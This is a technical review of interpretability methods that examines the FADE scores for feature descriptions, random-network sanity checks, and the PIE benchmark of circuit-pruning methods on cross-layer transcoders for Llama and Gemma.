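PURE splits neurons into virtual neurons without factorising a matrix. In the main tests it splits every neuron into two, even those with only one meaning. Its advantage over activations also held with three to five clusters. The tests cover only image classifiers and use CLIP in place of human judgement. Dreyer and colleagues suggest using human feedback or controlled cases with known meanings to check whether the virtual neurons are easier to understand.

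## FADE: scoring features on clarity and purity

To read a circuit, a person needs to know what each of its units responds to. Researchers usually have a language model describe each unit from the texts that activate it most strongly. Some of these descriptions are badly wrong, and a dictionary can hold tens of thousands of features, too many to check by hand.

*FADE* (Feature Alignment to Description Evaluation; Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) proposed four scores that automatically check a feature's description. The method requires the model that contains the feature, a large collection of ordinary text, and a second language model, the judge, to write and rate text.

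### The four scores

Clarity measures whether text written from the description activates the feature. The judge sees only the description and writes varied sentences that express the concept. The program then compares the feature's activations on these sentences with its activations on ordinary ones:

clarity = |2w − 1|

Here w is the share of pairs, each made of one written and one ordinary sentence, in which the written sentence activates the feature more. The score is the absolute value of the Gini coefficient. It is 0 if neither group tends to activate the feature more, and 1 if every written sentence activates it more than every ordinary one. It is also 1 if every written sentence activates it less, so neurons that encode a concept with negative activations can score well. The published formula treats a tie as if the written sentence had activated the feature less, which would give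 a perfect score to a feature that didn't activate on any sentence. The software presumably counts each tie as half, because Puri and colleagues report low clarity for many SAE features that seldom activate.

Responsiveness measures whether natural text that shows the concept activates the feature more than other text does. The judge rates 500 ordinary sentences, 50 from the feature's strongest activations and the rest from lower activation levels. It gives a sentence 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if it is partly present, and 2 if it is clearly present. Puri and colleagues drop the sentences rated 1, then use the clarity formula to compare those rated 2 with those rated 0.

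Purity measures whether the feature's strongest activations come only from the described concept. It uses the same ratings as responsiveness but summarises them by average precision:

purity = Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) · pⱼ

The program lowers an activation threshold step by step. At step j, the recall rⱼ is the share of sentences expressing the concept that have activations above the threshold, and the precision pⱼ is the share of sentences with activations above the threshold that express the concept.

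The last score concerns the feature's effect on what the model writes. Puri and colleagues call it faithfulness, but it is unrelated to the faithfulness of a circuit, so "steering faithfulness" is a clearer name. The model continues 50 ordinary texts by 30 tokens each, at seven strengths of the feature that include zero and negative values. The judge then rates whether each continuation expresses the concept. The score is

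(R_max − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

where R₀ is the share of continuations that express the concept with the feature switched off, and R_max is the largest share at any strength. If the concept appears in 2 of 50 continuations with the feature off and in 14 at the best strength, the score is 0.24/0.96, or 0.25. Choosing the best of seven strengths can only raise the score, so small positive values may be noise. The test is slow, so the researchers run it only on features whose clarity and responsiveness are both at least 0.5.

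FADE relies on four assumptions, which Puri and colleagues admit will not always hold:

- A sentence either expresses a concept or does not.
- A concept is rare in ordinary text, but a large enough collection contains some examples.
- A feature activates much more strongly on its concept than on other text.
- Changing the feature's activation predictably changes how much the model writes about the concept.

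High purity means that the description covers the feature's strongest activations, even if they span several unrelated topics. For example, a feature that responds to the word "is" and to names like "Brittney" could have high purity if its description listed both.

### How responsiveness and purity can disagree

Suppose the judge labels three sentences as expressing the concept and 100 as not expressing it. When all 103 are ranked from highest to lowest activation, three of the 100 come first, then the three concept sentences, then the remaining 97. Each concept sentence ranks above 97 of the 100 others, so w is 0.97 and responsiveness is 0.94. Purity is the average of the precisions at the three concept sentences, 1/4, 2/5 and 3/6, which is 0.38.

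Responsiveness is high because the 97 weak sentences outweigh the three strong ones. Purity is low because only half of the feature's top six sentences contain the concept, and none of the top three do.

Purity also depends on how many concept sentences are in the sample. If the sample had 30 concept sentences instead of three, all ranked just below the same three other sentences, responsiveness would still be 0.94, but purity would rise to 0.77. Purity scores are therefore not directly comparable between features for rare concepts and features for common ones.

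### Diagnosing a bad description

Different faults lower different scores. Puri and colleagues illustrate this with four features:

| Low scores | Likely fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity only | Description is close but imprecise | "Belt", for a feature that responds to "under someone's belt" |
| Clarity and purity | Feature also reacts to many unrelated words | A feature that responds strongly to "each" |
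| Purity only | Feature has other meanings | A polysemantic feature whose description covers its main concept |
| Responsiveness and purity | Description is too broad | A feature whose description covers far more than what activates it |

The "belt" feature responds to phrases like "with two wins under her belt". A judge asked to write sentences about belts will mostly write about clothing, which does not activate the feature, so clarity is low. Responsiveness and purity are high, probably because the judge sees the word "belt" in the feature's top sentences and accepts them as examples. Sentences about real belts would count against the description, but 450 samples from a collection of over five million sentences are likely to include few of them. Responsiveness and purity can therefore miss an overly broad description if its concept is rare, and clarity is needed to catch it.

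Descriptions that are too narrow cause the opposite problem. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 scoring formulas by randomly removing half of a correct concept's labels, to imitate a description that is too narrow, and by randomly doubling the labels, to imitate one that is too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Scores from the formula used for clarity and responsiveness fell for nearly all units when labels were added, but for only 53% when they were removed. Average precision, computed as it is for purity, fell for 96% and 99% of units in the same two tests, but narrowly missed the paper's pass mark in a theoretical version because of its results on perfectly balanced data.

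For instance, suppose a feature responds equally to cats and dogs but has the description "dogs". Among 1,000 sentences, ten about cats and ten about dogs fill the top 20 places, alternating and starting with a cat. Responsiveness is then 0.99 and purity is 0.50. Clarity would also be high, because every sentence about dogs activates the feature. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that scores based on generated text generally favour narrow descriptions, because the generated examples do not cover every form the concept takes. Only purity does much to guard against this.

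### Neurons and SAE features

Puri and colleagues tested about 1,000 randomly chosen units of each kind from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and also served as the judge. The table gives the average scores.

| Units | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Steering faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| SAE with 16,000 features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
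| SAE with 65,000 features | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

SAE features had purer activations than neurons, as one would expect if they are less polysemantic, but text generated from their descriptions was worse at activating them. Many had the same pattern of scores as the "belt" feature. For example, one feature's description mentioned the token "self" in object-oriented code, but the feature did not activate on some occurrences of "self". It scored 0.93 on responsiveness and 0.81 on purity, but low on clarity.

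The larger SAE scored lower than the smaller one on all four measures. Puri and colleagues suggest that it splits concepts more finely, which makes each feature harder to describe exactly. Some of the low scores arose because the researchers had split their text into sentences, which left no line breaks for the line-break features to respond to. The language model therefore described those features from unrelated sentences.

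The gap in steering faithfulness exaggerates the difference between neurons and SAE features. The researchers multiplied a neuron's current activation, which may be close to zero, by up to 50, whereas for an SAE feature they multiplied its largest activation in the dataset. The test also doesn't check whether the continuations make sense, so a model that just repeated a word could get the top score.

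### High simulation scores with low purity

Simulation is an older way to score a description. A language model predicts the feature's activation on each token from the description alone, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Puri and colleagues compared this score with FADE on descriptions of Llama-3.1-8B neurons that the research lab Transluce had published in 2024. The 10% of neurons with the highest simulation scores had only slightly higher clarity and responsiveness than the whole sample, and their purity was lower.

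One of these neurons has a simulation score of 0.77 for a description that lists names such as "Bryson" and "Brianna". Such names activate the neuron, so clarity and responsiveness are good, but purity is almost zero because the neuron also responds to the word "is" and to some patterns in code. Puri and colleagues then wrote a description that mentioned only "is", which raised purity considerably but lowered clarity and responsiveness, and it too left out some of what activates the neuron.

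Transluce trained its description-writing model on descriptions with high simulation scores. Puri and colleagues think this favoured clarity over responsiveness and purity, though the two groups also wrote their descriptions from different text.

### The choice of judge

Puri and colleagues tested smaller models as judges by comparing the models' ratings with GPT-4o's on about 288,000 sentences. The table gives the percentage agreement for each rating GPT-4o gave.

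| Judge | Concept absent | Partly present | Clearly present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 63.8 | 22.1 | 20.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.4 | 9.9 | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.0 | 14.6 | 85.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (compressed) | 88.7 | 31.5 | 92.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.4 | 44.8 | 79.3 |

The FADE paper concludes that models smaller than Llama-3.1-8B are probably not good enough to rate the sentences. The low agreement on partly present concepts matters less, because FADE discards those ratings. Mistakes on sentences where the concept is absent could matter more, because there are so many such sentences. GPT-4o mini disagreed with GPT-4o on 6.6% of them, or about 16,000, while GPT-4o found only 19,716 sentences in which the concept was clearly present. Any of those 16,000 that GPT-4o mini rated 2 would count as concept sentences and could distort both responsiveness and purity. The comparison also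 treats GPT-4o's ratings as correct, without checking them against human ratings.

### Scoring a pair of feature and description

FADE scores each feature together with a description of it, whereas human raters in the study by Marks and colleagues judged units directly. On the smaller Gemma SAE, purity averaged 0.35 when Llama-3.2-1B wrote the descriptions and 0.73 when GPT-4o did. A low score can therefore mean that the feature is hard to interpret or that the description is poor. A fair comparison of two sets of units requires the same description-writing model, prompt and text for both.

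None of the four scores measures whether a feature matters to a task. A feature for days of the week could score perfectly on all of them and contribute nothing to IOI. Steering faithfulness comes closest because it involves an intervention, but it measures how often a concept appears in continuations of random text, not whether the model relies on the feature to answer a particular prompt. Puri and colleagues also say this score is poorly suited to neurons that suppress a concept.

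The scores also do not reward descriptions that are easy to read. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, October 2025) used all four scores to test descriptions written in a small formal language. An expression in this language can match an exact string, any form of a word, or any word from a category such as colours. It can also be restricted to a context, for example to match colour words only in texts about politics. On SAE features from GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, these descriptions scored about as well as ordinary prose. Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for the two prose methods, a difference people would notice when reading a circuit of 100 features.

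Boggust and colleagues state that responsiveness and purity fall when a description is too narrow and stay high when it is slightly too broad. The claim about narrow descriptions is right for purity but largely wrong for responsiveness, as the example with cats and dogs shows.

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025), by the developers of FADE, uses it to test descriptions that draw on a model's weights. It finds the tokens with unusually strong connections to a transcoder feature and keeps those that activate the feature when the model runs. This method needs no language model to write the description, and for features that respond to particular tokens, its results matched or beat those of existing methods. For features that depend on context, the paper groups the activating texts by the earlier features and attention heads that contributed to the activation, much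 as PURE does for neurons, and has a language model describe each group.

### Repeating the measurement

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested how far purity and three other scores depend on arbitrary choices. They scored SAE features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, repeating the scoring with different random samples of activating text. They calculated what share of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features. For purity, the estimates were −0.01 and −0.08, so a feature's purity on one sample essentially did not predict its purity on another. The ten features with the highest purity on one sample were no more likely than chance to be in the top ten on another.

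Purity was much more stable when the researchers only reworded the descriptions, with values of 0.65 and 0.85. They used 10,000 short text sequences, far fewer than the millions of sentences Puri and colleagues used, so the full FADE procedure may be more reliable. The number of concept sentences can also vary between samples, which would change purity even if the feature ranked them equally well.

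Average scores were mostly stable even when individual scores were not. An average over a few hundred features is therefore better evidence than the purity of a single feature. Differences between types of SAE were usually smaller than those caused by the choice of text, sample, wording and description-writing model, so small differences in average purity between SAEs deserve little weight. The study did not test clarity or responsiveness.

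### Scores on random networks

A feature can match its description even if the model never learned it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They scored the descriptions by fuzzing, in which a language model sees a text with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks fit the description. The trained and random versions of the largest model had similar scores, but the trained version of the smallest model scored higher than the random one.

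The scores carried some information, because they fell almost to chance in a control that gave each token new random values every time it appeared. A network with random weights still treats the same token consistently, so an SAE can find a feature for the word "each", and "the word 'each'" describes it accurately. Most features of the random networks responded to only one or a few tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but the fuzzing scores did not reflect this difference.

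Heap and colleagues did not use FADE, but single-token features like these would probably also have high clarity, responsiveness and purity. Steering faithfulness should be close to zero, because an untrained model outputs random tokens at any feature strength.

Fuzzing has a separate weakness. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that in test items stored on Neuronpedia, the wrong examples usually have more marked tokens than the right ones. A rule that only counts marks, without using the description, reached 90% accuracy on 500 new features, compared with 84% for the language models that had scored them. This probably does not explain the results for random networks, because the control should also have scored well if the language model had been relying on such cues.

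Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, each feature's output direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A language model used descriptions of the features to predict which texts activate each one, with an accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE.

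This version is less random than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to the starting one. The encoder, which determines when a feature activates, was also free to learn. A stricter version fixed the encoder's directions at random values, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. Scores based on activations can therefore detect some kinds of randomness. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

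Other comparisons also depend on the test. *SAEBench* (2025) reports that SAEs on a trained model had only slightly higher description scores than SAEs on a random one, but were much better at isolating known concepts such as sentiment. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for readable features among the raw dimensions of three untrained models. It found none among 175 candidates in two of them and 11 in the third.

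People can be misled too. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that annotators found a pattern in the top-activating texts for 80% of a model's own coordinates and 82% of random directions. They found one in only 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences, so the texts that activate a random direction do have something in common.

FADE's clarity score needs a similar control because it compares sentences written by a language model with ordinary text. A feature that responds to the style of generated sentences could score highly regardless of its description. Chen recommends scoring each feature with other features' descriptions, which in FADE would show how much of a feature's clarity score comes from its own description.

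## A benchmark of selection methods on fidelity, clarity and purity

Describing every feature in a large dictionary takes a lot of work, and most of the features are irrelevant to any given task. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) therefore select a task's features first, then describe and score only those. This lets them compare selection methods by how readable the selected features are as well as how well the circuits work.

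The benchmark uses public cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), whose features can write to several later layers, for two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. Every method selects features from the same CLT, so the factorisation is fixed and only the selection method varies. The results therefore do not show whether CLT features are better units than autoencoder features or neurons.

### Prune, describe, score

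The two tasks are IOI, with 2,000 prompts, and completing Python docstrings. The Llama CLT has 524,288 features and the Gemma CLT has 425,984. On an average IOI prompt, 4,188 feature occurrences (one feature at one token position) are active in Llama and 5,190 in Gemma. Pruning keeps K of these occurrences per prompt, with K between 50 and 800.

GPT-5.2 then writes a description of each surviving feature, based on the 40 texts that activate it most. GPT-5 mini rates the description on three of the FADE scores (clarity, purity and responsiveness), using sentences it writes itself and 250 from Wikipedia. Because Wikipedia has little in common with the task prompts, a description that fits a feature only on IOI prompts should score badly.

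Chen and colleagues' PIE and Puri and colleagues' FADE measure clarity differently, so their clarity scores are not directly comparable. FADE uses ordinary text for the comparison sentences, because a language model told to avoid a concept may write unnatural ones. In PIE, the judge writes both the sentences that express the concept and those that do not, so a feature that merely responds to the style of generated text gains no advantage.

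Describing and scoring one feature costs about $0.0235. At that price, it would cost $12,321 for the whole Llama dictionary, $98 for all the features active on one prompt, and $2.35 for a circuit of 100 features. Because the same features recur across prompts, the K = 100 circuits for all 2,000 prompts contain only about 4,400 different Llama features, which cost $103 in total.

### Five ways to choose the features

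The simplest method keeps the features with the largest activations on the original prompt. It ignores whether they affect the answer.

FActP (Feature Activation Patching) perturbs one feature at a time and measures how the output changes, which takes over 4,000 runs of the model per prompt. It factorises nothing, although Chen and colleagues once mistakenly call it "factorization-based". An earlier version of their study called it "ACDC-style pruning", which is more accurate, but each ACDC test depends on earlier ones, while FActP tests each feature separately.

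Feature Attribution Patching (FAP) estimates these effects from gradients. The score of feature f at one token position is

S(f) = Δa · Σₛ (Wₛ · ∂L/∂hₛ)

where Δa is the feature's activation on the original prompt minus its activation on the changed prompt. Wₛ is the vector that the feature writes to layer s, hₛ is the activation vector it writes to, and L is the measure of the output. (The published formula also adds up token positions, although the budget counts each position separately.)

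For example, suppose a feature's activation is 2 on the original prompt and 0.5 on the changed one, and it writes to two layers. If the products of its write vectors with the gradients are 0.3 and −0.1, its score is 1.5 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.3. If the second product were −0.3, the two writes would cancel and the feature would score zero. FAP keeps the K features with the largest absolute scores, so it can keep features that lower the right answer's score.

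CLT-RelP is relevance patching applied to CLT features. The fifth method, FAP-Synergy, starts from the FAP ranking and revises it near the cut-off.

### Testing pairs near the cut-off

Two features may matter only in combination, in which case a score for each one separately can miss both. Testing all pairs among 4,000 features would take about eight million runs, so FAP-Synergy tests only a few:

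1. Rank the active features by their FAP scores.
2. Treat the highest-ranked features as the core, and those near the cut-off as the boundary. The boundary's size is set at 25%.
3. Pair each boundary feature b with eight core features c, and measure the synergy of each pair.
4. Add three times the synergy to the boundary feature's score, and keep the top K features in the new ranking.

The synergy of a pair is

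Syn(b, c) = M(b, c) − M(b) − M(c)

where M is how much of the task score returns when one restores the listed features. If the output needs both features, restoring either one alone achieves nothing and restoring both achieves everything, so the synergy is 1 − 0 − 0, or 1. If either feature is enough, the synergy is 1 − 1 − 1, or −1. The reranking therefore favours features that complement the core over features that duplicate it.

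This is sensible for a small circuit that only has to perform the task, but it works against completeness as Wang and colleagues define it. The backup heads of the IOI circuit duplicate the name movers, so a rule that rewards positive synergy does not favour keeping them.

Pairwise synergy can also miss larger groups. If an output needs three features at once, restoring any two has no effect, so every pair has a synergy of zero. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) avoid this by removing a known set of components together and measuring how much the effect of ablating each remaining component grows. They prove that this change is the sum of the interactions of every order between the component and the set.

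One test of the method removed the three name mover heads from GPT-2 small and ranked the remaining attention heads. A documented backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single ablation and 65% for attribution patching. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave only 40%, so the result depends on which heads are removed.

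FAP-Synergy could use the same idea in the opposite direction, by restoring the whole core with and without each boundary feature. This would take one run per boundary feature, plus one shared run for the core, and would include groups of three or more features. It might also choose different features, because a feature that complements one member of the core may duplicate another member.

### How well the circuits reproduce the model

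The table gives the average KL divergence between the full model and the model with only the selected features, where lower is better. The figures come from the earlier version of the study, which did not yet include CLT-RelP.

| Task and model | Method | K = 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, Llama | Activation size | 1.59 | 1.52 | 1.32 | 1.07 | 0.87 |
| | FActP | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.22 | 1.19 | 1.13 |
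| | FAP-Synergy | 1.22 | 1.12 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| | FAP | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| IOI, Gemma | Activation size | 1.29 | 1.25 | 1.18 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| | FActP | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| | FAP-Synergy | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| | FAP | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Docstring, Llama | Activation size | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| | FActP | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
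| | FAP-Synergy | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| | FAP | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Docstring, Gemma | Activation size | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| | FActP | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| | FAP-Synergy | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| | FAP | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

From K = 100 upwards, the two FAP methods are clearly the best. At K = 50, the smallest budget and the most important one for readability, FActP matches or beats plain FAP in every row, and it is slightly ahead of FAP-Synergy on IOI in Gemma. FAP-Synergy's advantage over FAP is largest at K = 50 and nearly gone at K = 100. By K = 400, the two FAP methods have identical scores on both tasks in both models. Features near the cut-off have smaller effects in larger circuits, so the choice between them matters less.

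The small circuits are not very faithful. At K = 50 or 100, every IOI circuit in the table has a KL divergence above 0.69, roughly the value for guessing between the two names. At K = 100, FAP's circuits changed the model's most likely next token on 44% of prompts in Llama and 58% in Gemma.

Chen and colleagues also report faithfulness, but their baseline is the model's score on the changed prompt instead of a fully ablated model's score. At K = 50, the circuits recovered only 15% to 34% of the model's IOI performance. FAP-Synergy achieved the 34%, and its faithfulness in the same model rose to 40% at K = 100, 55% at 200, 74% at 400 and 90% at 800. Faithfulness varied greatly between prompts, with standard deviations of 40 to 52 percentage points.

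A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.34 can favour the right or the wrong name, depending on the changed prompt. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3 on the original prompt. If the changed prompt reverses the answer and gives −3, the circuit's logit difference is −0.96, so the wrong name still has the higher logit. If the changed prompt gives 0, the circuit's logit difference is 1.02, and the right name has the higher logit.

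These circuits recover much less than the 100-feature agreement circuits that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found in Pythia-70M. This does not show that CLT features are worse, because they used a smaller model, a different task, a mean-ablated baseline, and error nodes to supply what the autoencoders missed.

To show how much pruning achieves, Chen and colleagues also selected active features at random. They needed about 4,000 random features to match FAP's KL divergence at K = 100, which they describe as a 40-fold compression. In Llama, however, 4,000 is about 95% of the features active on an average prompt, so the comparison shows little more than that a prompt has about 40 times as many active features as the circuit keeps. It is also surprising that keeping 95% of the active features would leave a KL divergence of 1.13, when FAP reaches 0.22 with 800. Losing a few essential features might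 do this much damage, but the comparison does not test this.

### Why FActP stops improving

FActP barely improves with a larger budget, even though it measures real effects and FAP only estimates them. On IOI in Llama, going from 50 to 800 features lowers KL divergence by 0.13 for FActP and 1.11 for FAP. The MIB benchmark had a similar result on Qwen, where patching every edge did worse than the gradient estimate.

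Part of the reason is that FActP can rank only the features with a non-zero effect, and on an average prompt there are only about 255 of these in Llama and 185 in Gemma. It orders the rest, which all score zero, at random. Chen and colleagues attribute the zeros to redundancy, because other features can compensate when one is missing. Rounding may also contribute, since low-precision arithmetic can turn a very small effect into an exact zero.

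This cannot be the whole explanation, because the improvement is already slow at values of K where most of the scores are non-zero. Between K = 50 and K = 200, FActP's KL divergence in Llama falls only from 1.26 to 1.22, while FAP's falls from 1.33 to 0.85. The features that FActP ranks between 50th and 200th evidently add little to its circuits, even though each has a measurable effect when patched alone.

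Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, explain how single effects can mislead. They prove that

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

where the interaction depends on what the rest of the model is doing. In the earlier example where either of two units is enough, each unit has a noising effect of 0 and a denoising effect of 1, so the interaction is −1. If the output needs both units, the interaction is +1.

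In real models, the two effects can rank components very differently. For attention heads on IOI in GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between them was 0.92 when the changed prompt swapped the two names and 0.51 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15. Denoising reveals the backup name movers, which noising misses, but switching to it does not solve the problem because it gives scores near zero to the duplicate token and previous token heads, which work only when other heads are active.

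Vaidyanathan and colleagues also show that the effect of removing a set of components is the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, plus the interactions within every pair and larger group. These interactions can be large. Removing all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference on IOI by less than removing only the 26 heads in the hand-found circuit. Pruning to 50 features removes thousands at once, so scores for single features may predict the result poorly.

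FActP and FAP both ignore interactions, so interactions do not explain why FAP does so much better. One likely advantage of FAP is that gradients give graded scores even to features whose individual effects are too small to measure. FAP can therefore rank features that FActP has to order at random. FAP's KL divergence falls steadily up to K = 800, which suggests that this ranking is useful.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether FAP selects too many features that raise the right answer's score and too few that lower it. They reserved a quarter of the places for each kind and filled the remaining half with the features that had the largest absolute scores. At K = 100, this affected neither the KL divergence nor the share of changed predictions. FAP already ranks features by absolute score, so it may have kept enough of both kinds.

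### Clarity and purity of the surviving features

To see whether selection favours readable features, Chen and colleagues compared the features in FAP's IOI circuits at K = 100 with 1,000 randomly chosen features. They counted a feature as uninformative if its responsiveness and purity were both below 0.5.

| Model | Features | Clarity | Purity | Responsiveness | Uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
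| Llama | Random | 0.585 | 0.326 | 0.455 | 46.7% |
| | FAP | 0.627 | 0.477 | 0.465 | 38.0% |
| Gemma | Random | 0.606 | 0.360 | 0.475 | 37.6% |
| | FAP | 0.635 | 0.524 | 0.534 | 34.1% |

Purity rises most, by about 0.15 in both models, while clarity rises by only 0.03 or 0.04. After selection, over a third of the features still lack an adequate description.

The gain in purity may not be due to FAP's ranking, because the random features seem to come from the whole dictionary, including many that are never active on IOI prompts. A better control would use features that are active on those prompts but have low FAP scores. Purity also favours common concepts, so features for names or for words like "and" have an advantage over features for rare topics.

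The revised study compares four of the methods at K = 50. The table gives the mean IOI results, with the reported standard deviations for clarity and purity.

| Model | Method | Clarity | Purity | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | CLT-RelP | 0.722 ± 0.042 | 0.608 ± 0.050 | 0.685 |
| | FActP | 0.735 ± 0.042 | 0.591 ± 0.048 | 0.649 |
| | FAP | 0.742 ± 0.041 | 0.573 ± 0.050 | 0.639 |
| | FAP-Synergy | 0.770 ± 0.039 | 0.622 ± 0.047 | 0.682 |
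| Gemma | CLT-RelP | 0.733 ± 0.043 | 0.691 ± 0.040 | 0.756 |
| | FActP | 0.734 ± 0.040 | 0.676 ± 0.040 | 0.737 |
| | FAP | 0.745 ± 0.039 | 0.670 ± 0.043 | 0.731 |
| | FAP-Synergy | 0.769 ± 0.038 | 0.699 ± 0.040 | 0.757 |

FAP-Synergy has the highest clarity and purity in both models, and Chen and colleagues report that the docstring results agree. But the differences are small. Its purity lead over CLT-RelP is 0.014 in Llama and 0.008 in Gemma, well within one standard deviation. Plain FAP has the lowest purity and responsiveness of the four in both models, behind FActP, so using gradients does not by itself select purer features.

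The reported standard deviations are about 0.04, whereas clarity had a standard deviation of 0.32 across individual random features. The average of 50 such features would have a standard deviation of 0.32/√50, or 0.045, so the reported figures probably measure how much a circuit's average score varies from prompt to prompt. If so, an average over many prompts could be much more precise than ± 0.04. However, the circuits for different prompts share many features, so the prompts are not independent samples. A fairer test would compare the methods on the same prompts and account for this overlap.

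The size of FAP-Synergy's gain is also puzzling. If the reranking replaced a quarter of the features in a Llama circuit, the new features would need to score on average 0.11 higher on clarity and 0.20 higher on purity than those they replaced. The synergy formula doesn't use feature descriptions, so it is unclear why the reranking would favour such readable features. In the earlier version of the study, FAP and FAP-Synergy have the same clarity and purity to three decimal places at K = 100.

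The scores at the two budgets are also hard to reconcile. In Llama, FAP's average clarity was 0.742 at K = 50 and 0.627 at K = 100. If both figures came from the same procedure, the second 50 features would have an average clarity of about 0.51, below that of random features. The scoring may have changed between the two versions, so the difference is weak evidence that smaller circuits contain clearer features.

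Differences between layers could also produce gaps of this size. For MLP neurons in Gemma 2 2B, Puri and colleagues found that average clarity ranged from 0.44 to 0.67 across four layers, and purity from 0.43 to 0.61. CLT features may vary less, but a method could still score better just because it selects more features from higher-scoring layers. Comparing methods within each layer would rule this out.

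A circuit with higher fidelity is not necessarily easier to read. At K = 100, prompts whose circuits had a lower KL divergence also tended to have clearer features, but the correlation was weak, at −0.36 in Llama and −0.17 in Gemma. The correlation between KL divergence and purity in Llama was 0.15, so circuits with a lower KL divergence tended to have slightly less pure features. A benchmark therefore needs to report fidelity and readability separately.

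### What the synergy step saves

Chen and colleagues argue that FAP-Synergy reduces the cost of describing a circuit by about 33%. On IOI, its circuits at K = 50 have a KL divergence of 1.22 in Llama and 0.82 in Gemma, while plain FAP reaches 1.22 and 0.81 only at K = 75. At $0.0235 per feature, using 25 fewer features saves $0.59 per prompt.

Their figure leaves out the computation needed to test pairs. If the boundary contains a quarter of K, it has about 13 features at K = 50. With eight partners each, the pairs need 104 runs, and the single features perhaps 50 more. FActP takes about 200 hours on one A40 GPU for 2,000 prompts, or less than 0.09 seconds per run. At that speed, the synergy step would add at most 14 seconds per prompt, or nearly eight hours for the whole dataset. Chen and colleagues report about 24 hours for both FAP and FAP-Synergy at small budgets, so the actual added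 time may be lower.

The saving also shrinks once descriptions are reused between prompts. Describing every feature in the Llama circuits at K = 100 costs $103 for all 2,000 prompts, so cutting a third of the bill for smaller circuits would save at most $34. The synergy step would cost about $8, assuming $1 per GPU hour. It would probably still save more than it costs, but the net saving would be much less than $0.59 per prompt.

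The 33% applies only to very small circuits. At K = 100, FAP-Synergy lowers the KL divergence by 0.01 in each model. Each feature added to a FAP circuit of that size lowers it by 0.002 to 0.003, so the gain is worth four or five features, or about 5%. Even this may be mostly rounding, because when Chen and colleagues tuned FAP-Synergy on 500 IOI prompts at K = 100, the best of 30 combinations of settings lowered the KL divergence from 1.140 to 1.139, less than one added feature would. At K = 800, the synergy step doubles the running time to 48 hours and improves nothing.

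FAP is only about eight times as fast as FActP overall, even though it needs just one forward and one backward pass per prompt where FActP needs over 4,000 runs. Ranking by activation size uses no gradients but, like FAP, takes about 24 hours, so most of FAP's time must go on steps other than computing gradients.

### A feature rescued and a feature lost

One of the Llama features that FAP-Synergy selected but plain FAP ranked just below the cut-off responds to tokens beginning with J, such as "J", "Java" and "Jacob". FAP-Synergy included it because it worked well with several core features, including one in layer 5 that detects given names (synergy 0.156). Chen and colleagues suggest that the model uses the initial J as evidence that "Jacob" is a name, so keeping both features preserves two steps of the computation.

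This is plausible, but the synergy score does not show that one feature feeds the other. Two features can also interact because a later component takes both as input, or because their effects combine nonlinearly at the output. An attribution graph would show whether the J feature connects directly to the name feature, and blocking that connection would test whether it matters.

The J feature's strongest negative synergy, −0.375, was with a feature specific to "Jacob". The two probably carry overlapping information about the same token. A circuit for prompts about Jacob could therefore include either the general feature or the specific one, and the choice might change a reader's impression of how the model recognises the name.

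The second example is a feature that responds to "and" between two names, as in a prompt that begins "Arthur and Ruby had a long argument". FAP and FAP-Synergy both keep it at K = 100 and drop it at K = 50. The smaller circuit may still favour the right name, but it no longer shows that the model represents the two names as a pair. Chen and colleagues present this as a risk of pruning too far.

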